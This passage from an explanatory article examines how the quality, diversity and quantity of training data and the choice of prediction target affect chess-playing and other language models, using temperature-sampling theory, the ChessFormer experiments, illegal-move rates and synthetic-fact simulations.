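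$$\bar{f}(y|x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

If the model draws its moves from this average, its expected result is also the average of the players' results, so it can't beat the best of them. But a model doesn't have to draw its moves that way. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, sharpens the probabilities before the draw. In its usual form,

$$p_\tau(y|x) = \frac{\bar{f}(y|x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} \bar{f}(y'|x)^{1/\tau}}$$

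At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the model always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote.

If ten players each find the right move 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder, a different one for each player, the right move has an average probability of 40% and each blunder 6%. A model that learns this average plays the right move 40% of the time at a temperature (τ) of 1, 82% at 0.5, and always at a temperature near 0. If all ten players made the same blunder, its probability would be 60%, and the model would blunder every time at a low temperature. In this example, lowering the temperature therefore helps only if the players' mistakes differ.

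To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter networks, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games from 2023, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

| Rating cap on the players | Result at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | Rated around 1500 |
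| 1300 | Rated around 1500 |
| 1500 | Not above the cap |

The models had no such advantage at a temperature of 1, as the theory predicts. For the model with the 1000 cap, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning, as judged by Stockfish, by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points, so the improvement seems to come mainly from avoiding occasional blunders.

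Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training data. Normalised entropy falls as the rating cap rises, so better players agree more about what to play. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does.

The experiment doesn't establish whether quality or diversity matters more. Raising the cap changes both the strength and the diversity of the players, and there are only three models. The two successful ones both stopped around 1500, so the limit may lie in the size of the network or in its training. A better test would keep the cap at 1000 and reduce variety, for example by training on a few players with similar styles.

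Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, varied quality and diversity separately, using invented facts instead of chess. They simulated experts who each knew a set share of the facts and believed something false about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on 10 million paragraphs by these experts, keeping the total fixed so that adding experts didn't add data. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time.

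The result arises because the right answer gets the most votes. About 20 of the 100 experts agree on it, while the other 80 are spread over many wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The simulation is the clearest evidence that diversity can make up for low quality, but it made the experts' errors independent by design.

In theory, one player is enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a player that usually plays the best move and otherwise moves at random. Some engine data comes close to this. In the *chess-soft-sf19* dataset, Stockfish seems to play a random move about one time in five, so in a position with 36 legal moves its preferred move would have a probability of about 81%. A model that learned these probabilities and played the most likely move would ignore the random ones, so it would get varied positions without learning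 to blunder.

In practice, the network would still have to predict what Stockfish finds by searching, and it would see most positions only once. Zhang and colleagues admit a similar gap between real chess and their theory, in which every player covers every position. The averaging must happen across positions the network treats as similar. If an engine consistently misjudges a type of position, averaging over its games won't remove the mistake.

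### Could the amount of data explain the gap?

There is also a strong case for quantity, especially in ordinary games. The table shows how often each of Balogh and Jelasity's next-token models chose an illegal top move in unseen games of the kind it was trained on.

| Training games | Moves (millions) | Illegal top moves |
|---|---|---|
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 37 | 3.60% |
| Random, 500,000 | 48 | 3.66% |
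| Random, 2 million | 194 | 0.86% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 642 | 0.23% |
| Random, 10 million | 969 | 0.14% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 1,138 | 0.15% |

The rates depend almost entirely on the number of moves. Suppose the error rate *e* falls as a power of the number of moves *N*:

$$e(N) = c\,N^{-b}$$

Fitting this curve to the two larger random sets gives *b* ≈ 1.1 and predicts an error rate of 0.22% at 642 million moves. Fitting it to the two human sets gives *b* ≈ 0.9 and predicts 0.26%. The engine-trained model's actual rate is 0.23%, so the number of moves alone was enough to predict the result.

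Two points always fit such a curve perfectly, so the close match is partly luck. Still, Balogh and Jelasity also find that larger datasets make models more robust to attacks, regardless of the data source and training objective.

The illegal-move oracle's results don't fit this explanation. Going from 500,000 random games to 10 million lowered the oracle's success rate only from 99.6% to 97.2%. The Lichess set has just 17% more moves than the largest random set, yet the oracle beat the human-trained model in only about 38.5% of games. Counting only illegal moves, the random-trained model still failed in 44.5% of games. The Manhattan results don't fit either, since those models learned almost nothing more about the map from 14 times as many shortest-route tokens.

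The number of training games therefore seems to explain a model's error rate in familiar positions much better than its performance against an opponent looking for its weak points. Quantity is also hard to separate from diversity, because a larger set of games normally contains more distinct positions.

### Does the prediction target matter more than the source?

Against the random mover, switching from the next-token to the legal-move objective almost removed the difference between data sources. The training target also affected playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues' best-move model was much weaker than the models trained on values, even with the same number of training records.

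But the near-tie against the random mover comes mostly from games that run past the longest training game. Balogh and Jelasity's separate count of illegal moves tells a different story. These are the rates per 1,000 moves for the largest datasets:

| | Random-trained | Engine-trained | Human-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token objective | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Legal-move objective | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

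With the same target, the engine-trained model makes almost three times as many illegal moves as the random-trained one. Changing the target lowers the engine-trained model's rate by about 40% but does not lower the human-trained model's. For this measure, the source matters at least as much as the target. However, the random mover favours a model trained on random positions, and the engine-trained model had the fewest moves to learn from, so the source may matter somewhat less than these figures suggest.

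Quality and diversity are also hard to separate, because a new training target usually brings new information. Switching from human moves to action values, for example, improves both the quality of the labels and the range of moves they cover. An experiment that makes this switch can't show that the target alone caused the improvement.

### How far do these results apply to other data?

Random games are useful because a chess program can guarantee that every move is legal. Most data has no such guarantee. A random string of English words, for example, breaks nearly all the rules of grammar and contains no true statements. The case for random data should apply best where a program can easily produce valid examples, as with the Manhattan routes. Varied ordinary text has to come from varied writers or from a model that already writes well.

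Quality is also easy to measure in chess, because Stockfish can score every move. In mathematics, researchers can at least check answers. *SPARQ* (2025) generated synthetic maths problems and filtered them for quality, diversity or both. Filtering for both gave the best results at almost every dataset size, on problems similar to the training data and on less similar ones. On the similar problems, quality alone helped more than diversity alone. That roughly fits the chess results, in which models trained on good games do well as long as play stays familiar. However, a generation method designed to improve both quality and diversity did worse than a simpler one.

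AlphaGo's memorisation problem could arise with any data where many similar examples share one label, such as a series of scans from the same patient. Adding more such examples helps little if the number of independent labels stays the same.

The averaging effect has some support outside games. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, though they didn't vary the diversity of the training data there. They distinguish removing errors from finding ideas that no expert would have had. Averaging has a more basic limit, according to Abreu and colleagues, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions, and a model that follows the majority will repeat them. Their simulated experts could still train a better model if they wrote mostly about what they knew, because the model then learned each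 topic mainly from experts who understood it.
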